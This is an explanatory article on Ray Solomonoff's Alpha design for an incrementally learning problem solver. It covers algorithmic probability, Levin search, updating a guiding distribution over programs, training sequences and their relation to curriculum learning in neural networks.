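# Solomonoff's Alpha: a design for a machine that learns from an ordered sequence of problems

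## The proposal and the ideas it rests on

Alpha is a design for a general problem-solving machine by Ray Solomonoff (1926–2009), an American researcher and one of the founders of the mathematical theory of induction. The machine would start with a few general methods and little knowledge, and receive problems in order of increasing difficulty. It would solve each one by searching through possible programs, giving the most time to the most probable. After each solution it would revise those probabilities so that it could solve harder problems. Solomonoff planned two phases. In Phase 1 the machine would learn functions from pairs of inputs and outputs. In Phase 2 it would work on optimization problems with a time limit, such as finding the best route it can for a traveling salesman in ten minutes, and could also try to optimize itself.

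At the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave artificial intelligence its name, Solomonoff circulated a manuscript called "An Inductive Inference Machine". According to Gács and Vitányi (2011), in *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926–2009*, it already stressed the reuse of old solutions and training sequences, in which earlier problems prepare for later ones. Algorithmic probability, the measure on which the later design depends, followed in 1960. By 1986, when *The Application of Algorithmic Probability to Problems in Artificial Intelligence* appeared, Solomonoff had described the whole cycle, in which the machine searches for a solution, compresses it into the probabilities, and takes the next problem. He developed the work further in a 1989 paper for an Israeli conference. On December 14, 2002, he presented a fuller system at the workshop *Universal Learning Algorithms and Optimal Search* in Whistler,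 Canada, and he wrote it up as *Progress in Incremental Machine Learning* (2003). His last account was *Algorithmic Probability, Heuristic Programming and AGI*. His wife, Grace Solomonoff (2026), recalls in *Ray Solomonoff and The New Probability* that he finished it in late November 2009, days before his death on December 7. Marcus Hutter, a fellow theorist of universal induction, read it for him on March 7, 2010, according to the program of AGI-10 (2010), a conference on artificial general intelligence.

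The name Alpha comes from Eray Özkural, a computer scientist who corresponded with Solomonoff. Özkural (2011), in *Diverse Consequences of Algorithmic Probability*, credits Solomonoff with "the design of Alpha" in 2002 and adds that Solomonoff made little mention of it afterwards. His citation there is to the 1989 paper, apparently by mistake, since he gives the date as 2002 twice. In his abstract for the 2002 workshop, Solomonoff called the design a general system for incremental machine learning, and the word Alpha appears in neither the abstract nor the 2010 paper. It is a convenient label for the design of 2002 to 2010, including both phases.

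### Algorithmic probability

Solomonoff treated every problem of prediction as a string of binary digits that someone wants to continue. To say which continuation is likely, one first needs a probability for every finite string. He took these from a universal computer, one that can imitate any other computer when given suitable instructions. Feed it random bits, as if by flipping a coin. It may print nothing, or print a little and stop, or go on printing forever. The algorithmic probability of a string x is the chance that the output begins with x:

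P(x) = Σᵢ 2^(−|sᵢ|)

Each sᵢ is a minimal program for x, and |sᵢ| is its length in bits. A minimal program is an input that makes the machine print x, perhaps followed by more output, but no longer does so if its last bit is removed. Coin flips produce a given n-bit program with probability 2^(−n), so short programs contribute most. No minimal program is the beginning of another, so their probabilities can be added.

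A toy machine illustrates the arithmetic, though it is too simple to be universal. If its first input bit is 0, it copies out whatever bits follow. If the first bit is 1, it reads one more bit and prints that bit forever. The string 0000 then has two minimal programs, 00000 (copy four zeros) and 10 (print 0 forever), so its probability is 1/32 + 1/4 = 9/32. The string 0110 has only the copying program, so its probability is 1/32. To predict the next digit, we divide the probability of the extended string by the probability of the string so far. The string 00000 has probability 1/64 + 1/4 = 17/64, so the digit after 0000 is 0 with probability 17/18. After 0110, 0 and 1 are equally likely. The short program 10 makes another 0 more likely after 0000, without a separate rule that favors repetition.

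Longer programs also contribute to an answer's probability. The 1986 paper illustrates this with a picture puzzle of the kind found in intelligence tests, using hypothetical code lengths. If one answer gave a set of figures with descriptions of 100, 103, 103 and 105 bits, and the other gave a set with descriptions of 105, 107 and 108 bits, the first answer would be 29.8 times as probable. Counting only the shortest description for each answer would make it 32 times as probable.

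How good are such predictions? Suppose a source emits bits according to some computable distribution μ that the predictor does not know. At each step, compare μ's probability that the next bit is 1 with the one that algorithmic probability gives, and square the difference. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that the expected total of these squares, over a sequence of any length, is at most

½ k ln 2 ≈ 0.35k

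where k is the length in bits of the shortest description of μ on the universal computer in use. A source with a 100-bit description allows a total squared error of about 35, for all time. Since a prediction that is off by 0.1 or more adds at least 0.01 to the total, the expected number of such misses is under 3,500, however long the sequence runs. Gács and Vitányi give a pretty case: a sequence whose even places hold the binary digits of π and whose odd places hold coin flips. The predictions approach certainty on the even places and one half on the odd ones.

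The theorem bounds the total squared error but not when the errors occur. Solomonoff inferred from the finite total that the squared error must shrink faster than 1/n, but Gács and Vitányi add the condition that the expected error falls smoothly. Without that condition, sizeable errors could keep occurring at ever longer intervals. There is also no bound if the source is not computable. For anyone who wants to build a machine, the most awkward limit is that the theorem concerns the exact value of P, which no machine can compute.

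### Incomputability and its price

Computing P(x) requires finding every minimal program for x. Some programs run for a very long time before they print anything, others never print anything, and Turing's work on the halting problem shows that no general procedure can tell the two apart. One can keep running more programs for longer, adding 2^(−|s|) whenever one of them, s, prints x. The total rises toward P(x), but no one ever knows how much is still missing.

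Solomonoff regarded incomputability as a virtue, because any method that can find every describable regularity has to be incomputable. He argued this by constructing a sequence that defeats any given computable predictor. Each bit is 1 if the predictor gives 1 a probability below one half, and 0 otherwise. The predictor is therefore wrong by at least one half at every step, so its total squared error grows by at least a quarter each time, without limit.

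Laplace's rule estimates the chance of a symbol from the number of times it has occurred so far, plus one. A sequence can be built to make the rule predict badly by always choosing the bit it considers less likely, or 0 when there is a tie. The rule starts by giving each bit a probability of 1/2, so the first bit is 0. It then gives 1 a probability of 1/3, so the second bit is 1. The probabilities return to 1/2, and the third bit is 0. The result is the simple alternating sequence 010101…, which Laplace's rule never learns to predict. A more sophisticated computable predictor needs a more complicated sequence, but one always exists and is itself computable, because generating it only requires running the predictor. This method doesn't work against algorithmic probability, which can't be computed.

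The philosopher Hilary Putnam had used the same construction in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap, whose courses Solomonoff had attended in Chicago, but drew the opposite conclusion from it. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, describes the conflict as one between two demands on a universal predictor, that it should eventually catch every computable pattern and that it should itself be computable. Solomonoff gave up the second demand. Sterkenburg argues that one may just as well conclude that there is no universal method of prediction.

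For Alpha, the important question is whether approximations to algorithmic probability are good enough. Solomonoff was sure that they are, and called the situation a "Win, Win". He compared it to the square root of two, which no fraction equals but which fractions can approximate as closely as anyone likes. He acknowledged that one can calculate a limit on the remaining error for √2, but never a useful one for algorithmic probability. He therefore offered a second comparison, the traveling salesman problem. When there are too many cities to find the shortest route, we can still tell which of two routes is shorter and use that one, without knowing how far it is from the best. He thought few practical applications need to know more than this. To estimate future errors, one can test a predictor on held-back data.

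The second comparison is better than the first, but it is also imperfect. A shorter route is useful in itself, whereas a closer approximation to P(x) is useful only for making a forecast, which is a ratio of two such quantities. More computing steadily improves each approximation but not necessarily their ratio, and Sterkenburg points out that a later approximation of a prediction may be less accurate than an earlier one. A more direct objection is that any approximation a machine can run is a computable predictor, so the recipe above defeats it. Solomonoff's theorem therefore cannot guarantee the accuracy of any predictions Alpha would actually compute. The approximations may still be good, but the case for them has to come from how well they do on real problems.

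### The choice of reference machine

All these probabilities depend on the choice of universal computer, called the reference machine. Solomonoff had shown early on that this dependence is limited. Any universal machine can imitate another by first reading a fixed translator program, so changing machines adds at most the translator's length to a program. He used the remaining dependence to give the system prior knowledge. A designer who knows something about the problems ahead can pick a language in which the likely solutions are short, and the system can still learn every computable regularity. Solomonoff compared this prior knowledge to that of an infant, which is born expecting to breathe air and ready to learn whatever language it hears.

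Experience can then be built into the reference machine too. After the system has solved a first problem, one alters the reference machine so that its predictions on the second problem match those the old machine would have made from both problems together. The altered machine sums up what the system has learned. An exact alteration exists but takes very long to construct, so Solomonoff proposed to approximate it. In practice, Alpha stores what it has learned in its guiding probability distribution, which gives its current probabilities over candidate programs.

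Sterkenburg has two reservations. The first is that "limited" can still mean large. For any given string, one can choose two universal machines that give it probabilities in any ratio. A translator of 1,000 bits can add about 350 to the total error that the bound permits, which is negligible in an endless sequence but a serious problem in a short one. The second is that the theory gives no reason to prefer one universal machine over another, so any such reason has to come from outside it and amounts to an ordinary assumption about what the data will be like. For any computable method, one can choose a universal machine and limits on computation that make the method count as an approximation to Solomonoff's ideal.

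Solomonoff would have accepted much of this, since he called the choice subjective and wanted it to be. But if a system initially relies on its designer's knowledge, its success is evidence for its starting language as well as for the theory. Özkural, who built a small system of this kind in the programming language Scheme, acknowledges that a high-level language already contains much intelligence, which his system uses.

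### Levin search

The machine still has to find the programs. In his 1986 paper, Solomonoff compares this search to a gambling house where every bet has the same prize, but each has its own price and its own chance of winning. A gambler who always takes the bet with the highest chance per dollar will spend the least, on average, before winning. The same reasoning applies to programs, with seconds in place of dollars, so the best order in which to test them is by t/p, running time divided by probability, smallest first.

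The trouble is that nobody knows how long a program will run until it has run. Leonid Levin, then in Moscow, published a way round this in 1973, and Solomonoff, who met him after Levin's move to Boston in 1978, called it Lsearch:

1. Set a small time limit T.
2. Run every candidate program for less than T times its probability, and check whether it solves the problem.
3. If none does, double T and go through the candidates again.

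If T is 1,000 seconds, a program of probability 1/100 gets ten seconds and a program of probability 1/100,000 gets a hundredth of a second. Programs that would run forever aren't a problem, because they too have a time limit.

The search time is easy to bound. The probabilities sum to at most one, so a round with limit T takes at most T. The earlier rounds had limits of T/2, T/4 and so on, which add up to less than T, so the whole search takes less than 2T. A solution with running time t and probability p is found in the first round where T exceeds t/p. If T only just exceeds t/p, the search takes at most about 2t/p, which is the bound both Solomonoff and Özkural state.

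Doubling the time limit T can overshoot t/p. For example, if a solution needs 3 steps and has probability 1/8, t/p is 24. With limits of 1, 2, 4 and so on, the program is allowed two steps at T = 16 and fails, then is allowed four at T = 32 and succeeds. By then the search may have used 63 steps, which is more than twice t/p, or 48. In the worst case, the search takes four times t/p. This hardly matters when t/p varies over many powers of ten.

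Solomonoff called t/p the conceptual jump size. It measures how hard a problem is for a particular machine at a particular stage of its education. Here t is the time needed to test a solution the trainer knows, and p is the probability the machine assigns to that solution. The machine may do better than this figure suggests by finding a solution the trainer had not thought of.

He also argued that the search comes within a factor of two of the fastest possible, provided that the probabilities already include everything known about the problem. He warned readers of the 1986 paper not to take this as a claim to have solved most of artificial intelligence, and rightly, because the result depends almost entirely on that condition. When the probabilities hold no useful knowledge, p halves with each additional bit of the solution's length. Solomonoff acknowledged in his 2002 abstract that simple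 Levin search is practical only for very small problems.

Özkural gives an example of the limits of Levin search. If the regularity behind the data takes about 400 bits to describe, the search needs on the order of 2^400, or roughly 10^120, times the running time of the solution, and no faster computer will help. The search is much shorter if the solution divides into ten parts of 40 bits each, and the machine meets a separate problem for each part and can reuse finished parts with almost no extra computation. Ten searches of about 2^40 take some 10^13 times the running time of a part, which ordinary computers can manage if each trial is short. Real problems seldom divide so neatly, and referring to earlier parts takes additional bits, but the search shrinks by a factor of more than 10^100, which leaves plenty of room for both complications. Solomonoff wanted a machine that learns in steps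 because of this reduction.

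## How the system solves a problem and learns from the solution

A machine can reuse finished parts only if it keeps them. In his 2003 lecture *The Universal Distribution and Machine Learning*, Solomonoff pointed out that the General Problem Solver, a famous program by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, lacked this ability. If it took a long time to solve a hard problem, it took just as long when given the same problem the next day. Alpha would build on its solutions, and Solomonoff's 2010 paper describes how this works in Phase 1.

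### One cycle of Phase 1

A Phase 1 problem pairs an input with an output, each of which can be a string, a number or a mixture of the two. Classification, curve fitting and grammar discovery all fit this form. The machine looks for a function that turns the input into the output, and writes its candidates in a universal language such as Lisp or Forth. Solomonoff wanted the language to have a context-free grammar, a set of rules that each expand one symbol into others, whatever symbols surround it. To build a candidate, the machine starts from the symbol for a whole function and applies rules until only words of the language remain. These choices form a tree, and at a node with k choices, each choice starts with probability 1/k. A candidate's probability is the product of the probabilities of the choices that built it.

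In a toy language, an expression can be the input x, the number 1, a sum of two expressions or a product of two expressions, so k is 4. To write x × x, the machine chooses a product and then x twice, which has a probability of (1/4)³, or 1/64. The fourth power, written as (x × x) × (x × x), needs three products and four x's, so its probability is (1/4)⁷, or 1/16,384.

Levin search then tests the candidates until one produces the right output. The search favors a low ratio of running time to probability, so a fast function can turn up before a slower, more probable one, although Solomonoff wrote that the most probable functions come up first. Özkural notes that the search can continue after its first success to find these more probable functions.

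The machine next adds the solution to its record of earlier ones. In the simplest version, this record is a sequence of functions in reverse Polish notation, which puts each operation after the things it operates on, so x × x becomes x x ×. A compression program looks for regularities in the sequence. Any regularity that shortens the record also helps predict how it will continue, so it gives a probability for every function that might come next. These probabilities guide the search on the next problem. Solomonoff wanted the machine to learn from its failures as well.

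### Methods of updating

In Solomonoff's account, the guiding distribution must make frequently useful functions more probable and identify the contexts in which each applies.

The simplest update is Laplace's rule, which adds one to the count of each choice before computing probabilities. After the toy machine has solved x × x, its record contains one product and two x's, so the rule gives x a probability of 3/7, a product 2/7, and a sum and the number 1 each 1/7. This raises the probability of the fourth power from 1/16,384 to about 1/1,270. Laplace's rule changes only the probabilities of existing choices. The machine can gain more by storing squaring as a function, which becomes a fifth choice in the grammar. The fourth power is then the square of the square of x, which takes three choices and has a probability of 1/125 even if all five choices are equally likely. For the eighth power,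 Laplace's rule gives the written-out product a probability of about one in 5.7 million, and the stored square gives one in 625.

Prediction by partial matching (PPM), a fast method from text compression, estimates each symbol from the symbols just before it, and uses a shorter string if the longer one has not occurred. Given enough squares in the record, it would learn to expect × after x x. Solomonoff considered PPM a good first choice for Alpha. Variants of it were among the best entries in a contest to compress 100 million bytes of Wikipedia, and most of the improvements came from combining several predictors that use context in different ways.

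PPM captures common phrases and some of their context. But a program is a tree, and symbols that are adjacent in its written form may be on distant branches. Solomonoff conceded that PPM needed much modification before it could recognize useful subfunctions and control when to apply them. The changes were easy to specify in theory but seemed difficult to implement with any speed. Özkural investigated PPM at Solomonoff's suggestion and found it inadequate for guiding Lisp-like programs.

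A record of past solutions also contains no information about the current problem. If the input is a list, for instance, operations on lists should become more probable before the machine writes any symbols. Solomonoff therefore wanted the probability of the next symbol to depend on the current input as well as on the part of the candidate already written. Ideally, this dependence could be any function a computer can express, but he acknowledged that few prediction systems are that general.

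Genetic programming comes closer to it. This method keeps a population of programs, varies and recombines the better ones, and discards the rest. It can discover recursive functions, which call themselves. If the solutions so far were a square, a square of a square and a square of a square of a square, a recursive model could predict the next by squaring the last one, at any depth. The method is slow, though. Solomonoff mentions in *Abstracts of Selected Publications of Ray Solomonoff* that John Koza's genetic programming system had run for about a month on a cluster of 1,000 Pentium computers for some of its harder problems. He expected his own modifications to speed it up dramatically, but he thought the early stages of learning could do without recursive models.

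Özkural (2011), in *Teraflop-scale Incremental Machine Learning*, went after the missing subfunctions directly. His system attaches a probability to each rule of the grammar and updates the grammar in four ways:

1. It moves the probability of each rule one eighth of the way toward the rule's frequency in past solutions. A rule with probability 0.25 and frequency 0.5 moves to about 0.28, and a rule that has never occurred keeps some chance.
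2. It adds the newest solution as a function that later programs can call, with half of the probability that the grammar reserves for past solutions.
3. It strips a solution of its details step by step and stores the patterns that remain, as templates for later programs to fill in.
4. It searches all solutions for subprograms that occur at least twice and adds them as ready-made expressions.

Özkural explains that the first method cannot add much by itself, since a fixed set of rules has a limited number of probabilities in which to store information. The grammar has to grow, and the other three methods add to it. They do less to determine when a function applies. Each choice in his grammar is independent of the choices around it, and he acknowledges that this limits what the distribution can express.

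### What compression is worth

Solomonoff measured the value of an update by how well it compresses the solutions. If a predictor gives a text probability S, a coding method can store the text in −log₂ S bits (Solomonoff, 2009, *Algorithmic Probability*). Halving the length of a description therefore raises its probability from p to the square root of p.

In Solomonoff's example, a test takes 10⁻⁶ seconds and the solution has a probability of 10⁻¹⁶, so the search takes about 10¹⁰ seconds. He gives this as about 330 years, though it is nearer 317. A compression ratio of two raises the probability to 10⁻⁸ and cuts the search to 100 seconds. Small differences in the ratio greatly change the search time. At a ratio of 1.5 the search would take about 13 hours, and at 3 about a fifth of a second.

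PPM achieves a compression ratio of about three on English text, and a recent version had reached 6.33 on a 71-kilobyte Lisp file. Much of the second figure came from long function names, which compress well but don't help in finding a function. Setting these names aside, Solomonoff guessed that Alpha could expect a ratio of more than two and perhaps as high as three.

This ratio may well be too generous. The compressor had a long file to work with, but a machine at the start of its training has only a handful of short solutions, and Solomonoff remarked that the full advantage would come only with long training sequences. The ratio is also an average over a whole file, including its repetitions. A problem is included in a training sequence because its solution contains something new, and the new part is the hardest to compress. A probability of 10⁻¹⁶ corresponds to about 53 bits. If half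 of those bits are new to the machine, even perfect prediction of the other half yields a ratio of only two.

### Several solutions, several machines

One example often has more than one explanation. Given the input 3 and the output 9, the toy machine could answer with x × x or with x + (x + x). For an input of 4, the first function predicts 16 and the second 12.

In what Solomonoff called a more realistic version of Phase 1, the machine looks for several functions for each problem. With ten problems and two functions for each, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, ways to pick one function per problem, and each selection is a code for the whole set. The machine compresses all of these codes and keeps the shortest, say 30. For a new input, it averages their predictions with weights of 2^(−length), so a code ten bits longer than another gets about a thousandth of the weight. The same 30 codes set the probabilities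 for later searches. Because the machine compresses the functions together, the shortest code can include a function that is less probable by itself than an alternative. For example, x + (x + x) might add fewer bits than x × x to a record full of sums.

The system keeps several codes rather than only the best one because a weighted mixture can predict more accurately. In *A Few Notes on Multiple Theories and Conceptual Jump Size*, Grace Solomonoff quotes a 1984 note in which her husband separated two meanings of "best". One is having the highest probability, and the other is giving the smallest expected error in prediction, for which he wanted a weighted mixture of theories. She compares a string that has one program of 100 bits with a string that has 2⁵⁰ programs of 110 bits each. The second string is 2⁴⁰ times as probable, although each of its programs is longer. She also quotes his 1964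 remark that, for very long strings, almost all of the weight goes to the single best theory, so the mixture may add little accuracy once there is plenty of data of one kind.

Ray Solomonoff wanted the machine to keep several solutions to each problem mainly because they may help with later problems. The model that has worked best so far may fail on the next problem. When this happens to scientists, they often build new theories from parts of discarded ones. A machine that kept only its best solutions would have fewer parts to use. However, the number of combinations grows quickly. Thirty problems with two solutions each give more than a billion codes, far too many to compress one by one, so a longer training sequence needs some way of choosing which combinations to examine.

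Averaging also works across machines. Different research groups could train their own systems on different sequences and merge the guiding distributions, with weights that depend on context, if the groups used similar reference languages and update methods. Solomonoff expected the merged machine to be more intelligent than any of its components. But he saw a weakness in simple merging, which does not combine functions from different machines into new ones, and he quoted John von Neumann's remark that ten experts in one room are good for a difficult problem, but ten experts in one head are far better. If one machine has learned to square numbers and another to add up a list, the merged distribution favors both operations but contains no function for a sum of squares, so the search still has to construct one.

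### Phase 2

In Phase 2, the machine can choose its method as well as its program. It starts with a small set of problem-solving techniques, including Levin search, and a general conditional probability distribution. Given the description of a problem, the distribution assigns each technique a probability of being the best way to solve it. Solomonoff used "probability" here to mean the estimate made by the best model the machine can find in the time available.

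These probabilities determine how much time the machine spends on each technique. Suppose that, for a certain equation, it gives algebraic manipulation a probability of 0.7, a numerical method 0.2 and Levin search 0.1. If it divides 100 seconds in proportion, they get 70, 20 and 10 seconds. Afterwards, the machine updates the distribution and may also modify, add or delete techniques. In *Omega*, a design for a successor to Alpha, Özkural (2018) calls Alpha open-ended because it can invent and keep new methods. The distribution also supplies context that a plain record of solutions lacks, since it is conditioned on the problem.

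Solomonoff believed that most problems in science and engineering, though perhaps not all, fall into two classes. In an inversion problem, the machine has a procedure M and a result s, and must find an x for which M(x) = s. Examples include solving equations, proving theorems and symbolic integration. The search ends when the machine finds such an x. In a time-limited optimization problem, M gives every x a score, and the machine must find an x with as high a score as possible before a deadline. His standard example is having six months to design a car that meets certain specifications at the lowest cost. The machine usually cannot prove that no better answer exists, so it returns the best one it has found when time runs out.

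Inductive inference belongs to the second class, so the machine can work on its own update. In his 2009 chapter, Solomonoff scored a predictive model by adding the length of its description in bits to −log₂ S, where S is the probability the model gives to the data; lower scores are better. Suppose the data are the machine's own record of problems, techniques and results. A 50-bit model that gives this record a probability of 2⁻²⁰⁰ scores 250. A 120-bit model that gives it a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ scores 220, so the longer model is better. Searching for the lowest score before a deadline is an ordinary optimization problem, and Solomonoff proposed giving it to the machine as one of its regular tasks. He thought Levin search would even allow the whole system to replace itself with a more efficient one.

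In principle the search can find any better update procedure that has a program, but as usual it takes time proportional to t/p. Here t is large because the machine has to test each candidate by running it over a long record of problems, and p is very small because a machine with little training gives a complicated procedure a very low probability. Solomonoff therefore planned to use simple models without recursion for the first updates, and to have the machine work on the problem of updating itself, with fully recursive models, after suitable training. The machine needs a good initial update method to reach the stage where self-improvement can help, so self-improvement cannot make up for a poor one.

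### The limit on the speed-up

Özkural calculated how much one solution can help in finding another. Let H(s) = −log₂ P(s), the information in a solution s measured in bits. The bound on the search time, 2t/P(s), then becomes

t × 2^(H(s) + 1)

Once the machine has learned from a first solution s₁, a second solution s₂ requires only H(s₂ | s₁) bits, the information in s₂ that s₁ does not supply. The difference, H(s₂) − H(s₂ | s₁), is the information that the two solutions share. If they share m bits, the bound on the second search falls by a factor of 2^m at best. The time saved is

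t₂ × 2^(H(s₂) + 1) × (1 − 2^(−m)) − t_u

where t₂ is the running time of the second solution and t_u is the time that the update takes.

Achille and Soatto later proved a more general result of this kind in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025), and credited Solomonoff with the underlying idea. In their theorem, the logarithm of the greatest possible speed-up equals the information that the solution shares with all the training data. They also proved that this logarithm cannot exceed the length of the shortest program for the process that generates the data and the tasks. A machine can therefore gain little speed from experience if that process is very simple.

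The time spent updating can take away most of the gain from learning. Suppose the second solution contains 40 bits, shares 25 of them with the first, and takes a microsecond to test. Without learning, the bound on the search is about 25 days. With learning, it is less than a tenth of a second, an improvement by a factor of more than 33 million. But if the update takes an hour, the second problem takes about an hour in total, and the improvement falls to a factor of about 600. Later problems may benefit from the same update, which spreads the hour over more problems, but each of them adds an update of its own.

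Özkural's calculation also assumes that the machine can recall the first solution instantly, which he calls unrealistic. Reusing a solution takes bits as well, which Özkural describes as a time penalty on the search. A program needs ten bits to specify one of 1,024 equally probable stored functions, and those bits multiply the search time by 1,024. If writing the function out again would take only eight bits, it is better to do that. A guiding distribution that narrows the choice to four likely functions reduces the ten bits to two.

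## Training sequences and their relation to curriculum learning

Alpha can reuse what it learned from problems it has already solved, and a trainer chooses those problems. In his 2002 abstract, Solomonoff called the training sequence perhaps the most critical component of the system. Each problem should require the machine to devise a new concept but still be within its capacity.

### What a sequence is for

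The trainer already knows the answers to the early problems and sets them to give the machine reusable functions. Solomonoff therefore judged a sequence by how many problems outside it the machine could solve afterwards. He thought that for a sequence to do well on this test, its solutions should use a fairly small number of powerful functions.

Solomonoff had worked out the main argument for ordering problems decades earlier, in a set of working notes titled *LevinSearch79* (Solomonoff, 1979). He planned to split a large body of data into separate problems, because the parts are easier to encode than the whole and give feedback sooner. He would then order them so that regularities in the early parts helped with the later ones. Without both steps, he wrote, the task is usually "TransComputable", or out of practical reach. He wanted each new solution to need only about 10 bits beyond what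 the machine already had, or perhaps 20 if candidates were quick to test. Ten extra bits multiply the testing time by about a thousand, and 20 by about a million.

In an invented example, a language has ten equally likely symbols, and each test takes 10⁻⁶ seconds. A 13-symbol solution has a probability of 10⁻¹³, so its conceptual jump size, the testing time divided by the probability, is 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days. This solution consists of one symbol that joins two copies of a 6-symbol subfunction. The trainer can first set a problem that the subfunction solves by itself, with a jump size of one second. The machine then adds the subfunction to its language as an eleventh symbol. The original problem now has a three-symbol solution, and if all eleven symbols are equally likely, its jump size is 11³ × 10⁻⁶ seconds, or about 0.0013 seconds. The trainer has replaced one step of 43 bits with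 steps of 20 and 10 bits, the sizes Solomonoff had in mind in 1979.

Adding a function also slows the search for solutions that don't use it. With eleven equally likely symbols instead of ten, a 13-symbol solution that doesn't use the subfunction takes about 3.5 times as long to find. If the trainer added a hundred functions to the original ten symbols, all equally likely, the search for an ordinary six-symbol program would grow from one second to about 20 days. A few powerful functions are therefore better than many narrow ones. A good guiding distribution reduces the slowdown, but the machine has to learn where each function applies from the training sequence.

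### Checking the next step

Before setting a problem, the trainer can check whether it is suitable by calculating the conceptual jump size of a known solution. If the result is a minute, the problem is suitable. If it is a century, the machine needs easier problems first. Solomonoff chose the name by analogy with human problem solving, according to a 1997 recollection quoted by his wife, Grace Solomonoff. In 1986 he also recommended the calculation as a debugging tool, since it shows whether a search is slow because t is too large or p is too small. Faster computers and algorithms reduce t, and short codes for common sequences of operations raise p.

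A trainer can also use this probability to measure learning, by tracking it during training for a problem whose solution is known. In the example above, it rises from 10⁻¹³ to about 1/1,300 before the machine attempts the problem. Solomonoff expected such probabilities to rise throughout a well-constructed sequence, and proposed the increase as a rough measure of the machine's rate of learning.

The machine may find another solution before the function the trainer had in mind, even if that function has a small jump size. A trainer who gives the input 2 and the output 4 to teach squaring may teach doubling instead, since x + x is as short as x × x. The machine would then solve the problem without learning the function it needs for later ones. Adding a second pair, 3 and 9, would rule out doubling.

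Calculating jump sizes also becomes harder as training goes on. With simple Levin search, the trainer can always estimate the time to a known solution. This is difficult for some modified versions, and Solomonoff admitted that writing sequences for them could become as hard as teaching people. Eventually the trainer no longer understands the machine well enough to calculate jump sizes and has to treat it like a human student. The trainer observes which problems are easy or difficult for it, infers which functions it has learned, and sets problems to teach the missing ones. Solomonoff (1989), in *A system for machine learning based on algorithmic probability*, hoped that such work would also improve the teaching of people.

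This kind of inference is much less reliable than the precise calculation, which the trainer can no longer use once the problems become hard. A failure may mean that the machine lacks a function, or that it has the function but gives it a low probability in this context.

### Writing the problems

Solomonoff described two ways to design a training sequence. A bottom-up sequence begins with problems that are easy to solve with the basic operations of the reference language. Each later set of problems requires simple combinations of the functions learned so far. In top-down design, the trainer starts with a difficult problem whose solution is known, splits the solution into simpler functions, and writes a problem for each. The trainer splits those functions in turn until only basic operations remain, then gives the machine the problems in reverse order.

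For example, suppose the final problem is to find the distance between two points on a plane. The solution subtracts the coordinates, squares the two differences, adds the squares and takes the square root. The machine has to learn squaring before the sum of two squares, but it can learn subtraction before or after squaring. Solomonoff describes the functions as only partially ordered, which gives the trainer some freedom in arranging them. Bottom-up design keeps the steps small but may not lead to any problem of interest. Top-down design leads to a chosen problem, but it only works if the trainer can split the solution into parts.

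Both methods depend on a trainer who knows the solutions. Grace Solomonoff quotes Alex Solomonoff asking how the machine would learn things that no one knows. He proposed running short Levin searches on all the available data and making a training sequence from any regularities they found. He saw that this would be very slow, since there are "a million ways" to divide the data into pieces small enough to search.

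Ray Solomonoff worked mainly on elementary algebra, and his 1986 paper describes an early lesson, in which the machine learns arithmetic notation from examples such as these:

- 35, 41, + : 76
- 8, 9, × : 72

The machine has to compute the number after the colon from the three items before it. It has seven symbols: R₁, R₂ and R₃ for those items, and Add, Sub, Mul and Div for the operations. The solution to the first example is R₁ R₂ Add. If all seven symbols are equally likely, its probability is 1/343, about 190 times that of writing out 76 as a 16-bit number. After many examples, the machine finds that solutions almost always begin with R₁ R₂. It then has to choose only the operation, so if the four operations are equally common, the probability rises to about 1/4. Finally, it finds that the operation depends on the sign in the third position, and the probability of the correct solution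 approaches one. This last improvement requires a guiding distribution that depends on the current problem.

Solomonoff planned to continue with algebraic expressions and simple equations, then harder equations, symbolic differentiation and integration. For further material, he suggested the definitions of operations in the mathematical software packages Maple and Mathematica, and G. S. Carr's *Synopsis of Elementary Results in Pure and Applied Mathematics*, from which the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan had learned much of his mathematics. Solomonoff wanted the machine to work much as Ramanujan did, by imaginative leaps and numerical checks. Once the machine understood algebra, it could learn to understand English sentences about algebra, though not word problems, which usually require knowledge of the outside world.

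Recursive functions were a harder lesson, in which the machine had to find a function from its values for several consecutive whole numbers. A programmer could work out how people do this and write a program that uses the same method, but Solomonoff wanted the machine to discover the method for itself, or at least to learn when to use it or how to break it into reusable parts. In his last paper he still called the design of suitable sequences and guiding distributions a "continuing problem".

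Solomonoff expected some jumps between problems to be too large for the machine, because people don't understand their own learning well enough to divide every step into smaller ones. The trainer could then simplify the problem or give related problems as hints. If these failed, the trainer could resort to "Brain Surgery", programming the missing function directly into the reference language. Solomonoff wanted to avoid this where possible. The machine doesn't learn to make such jumps itself when the trainer supplies the function.

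More computing power can also get a machine across a large jump. Levin search is easy to divide among many processors, which makes it tempting to try fairly difficult problems on a machine with too little training. Solomonoff warned that success of this kind owes more to progress in hardware than to any understanding of machine learning. In the example above, a computer a thousand times faster would reduce the jump size of the 13-symbol solution from 116 days to under three hours. But the machine would store the solution as a whole, and unless its update detected the repeated part, it would have no subfunction to reuse. The slower machine could learn the subfunction first and solve both problems within seconds.

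In an abstract on the past and future of machine learning, Solomonoff wrote that faster computers had made training sequences much easier to write, because the machine could make larger jumps between problems. The benefit is limited, since a thousandfold increase in speed allows jumps only about ten bits larger.

### Curricula for neural networks

Neural networks can also learn from examples ordered from easy to hard. Bengio, Louradour and colleagues (2009) named this practice in *Curriculum Learning*. They traced the idea to Jeffrey Elman's 1993 work on networks that learn grammar, and compared it to shaping, the training of animals in small steps. They did not cite Solomonoff, who had published a paper on training sequences in 1962, so the resemblance is not evidence that he influenced them.

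Neural networks are usually trained by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes all of a network's many adjustable numbers by small amounts in the direction that reduces the error on the current examples. Bengio and colleagues defined a curriculum as a series of weightings of the training examples. Easy examples have most of the weight at first. During training, no example's weight falls, the variety of examples grows, and by the end every example has full weight. They suggested that this helps in the same way as first minimizing a smoothed version of a complicated function, then gradually restoring the detail. The network may learn faster and reach a better final state.

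In one experiment in "Curriculum Learning" (Bengio et al., 2009), a network learned to distinguish rectangles, ellipses and triangles. It did best when it spent the first half of the available training time on squares, circles and equilateral triangles. A network that trained on both sets of shapes together did worse, so the extra examples alone do not explain the gain. In another experiment, a language model started with the 5,000 most common words and added 5,000 more at each stage. On new text, the average logarithm of the rank it gave to the correct next word was 2.78, compared with 2.83 without a curriculum, a small but statistically significant difference.

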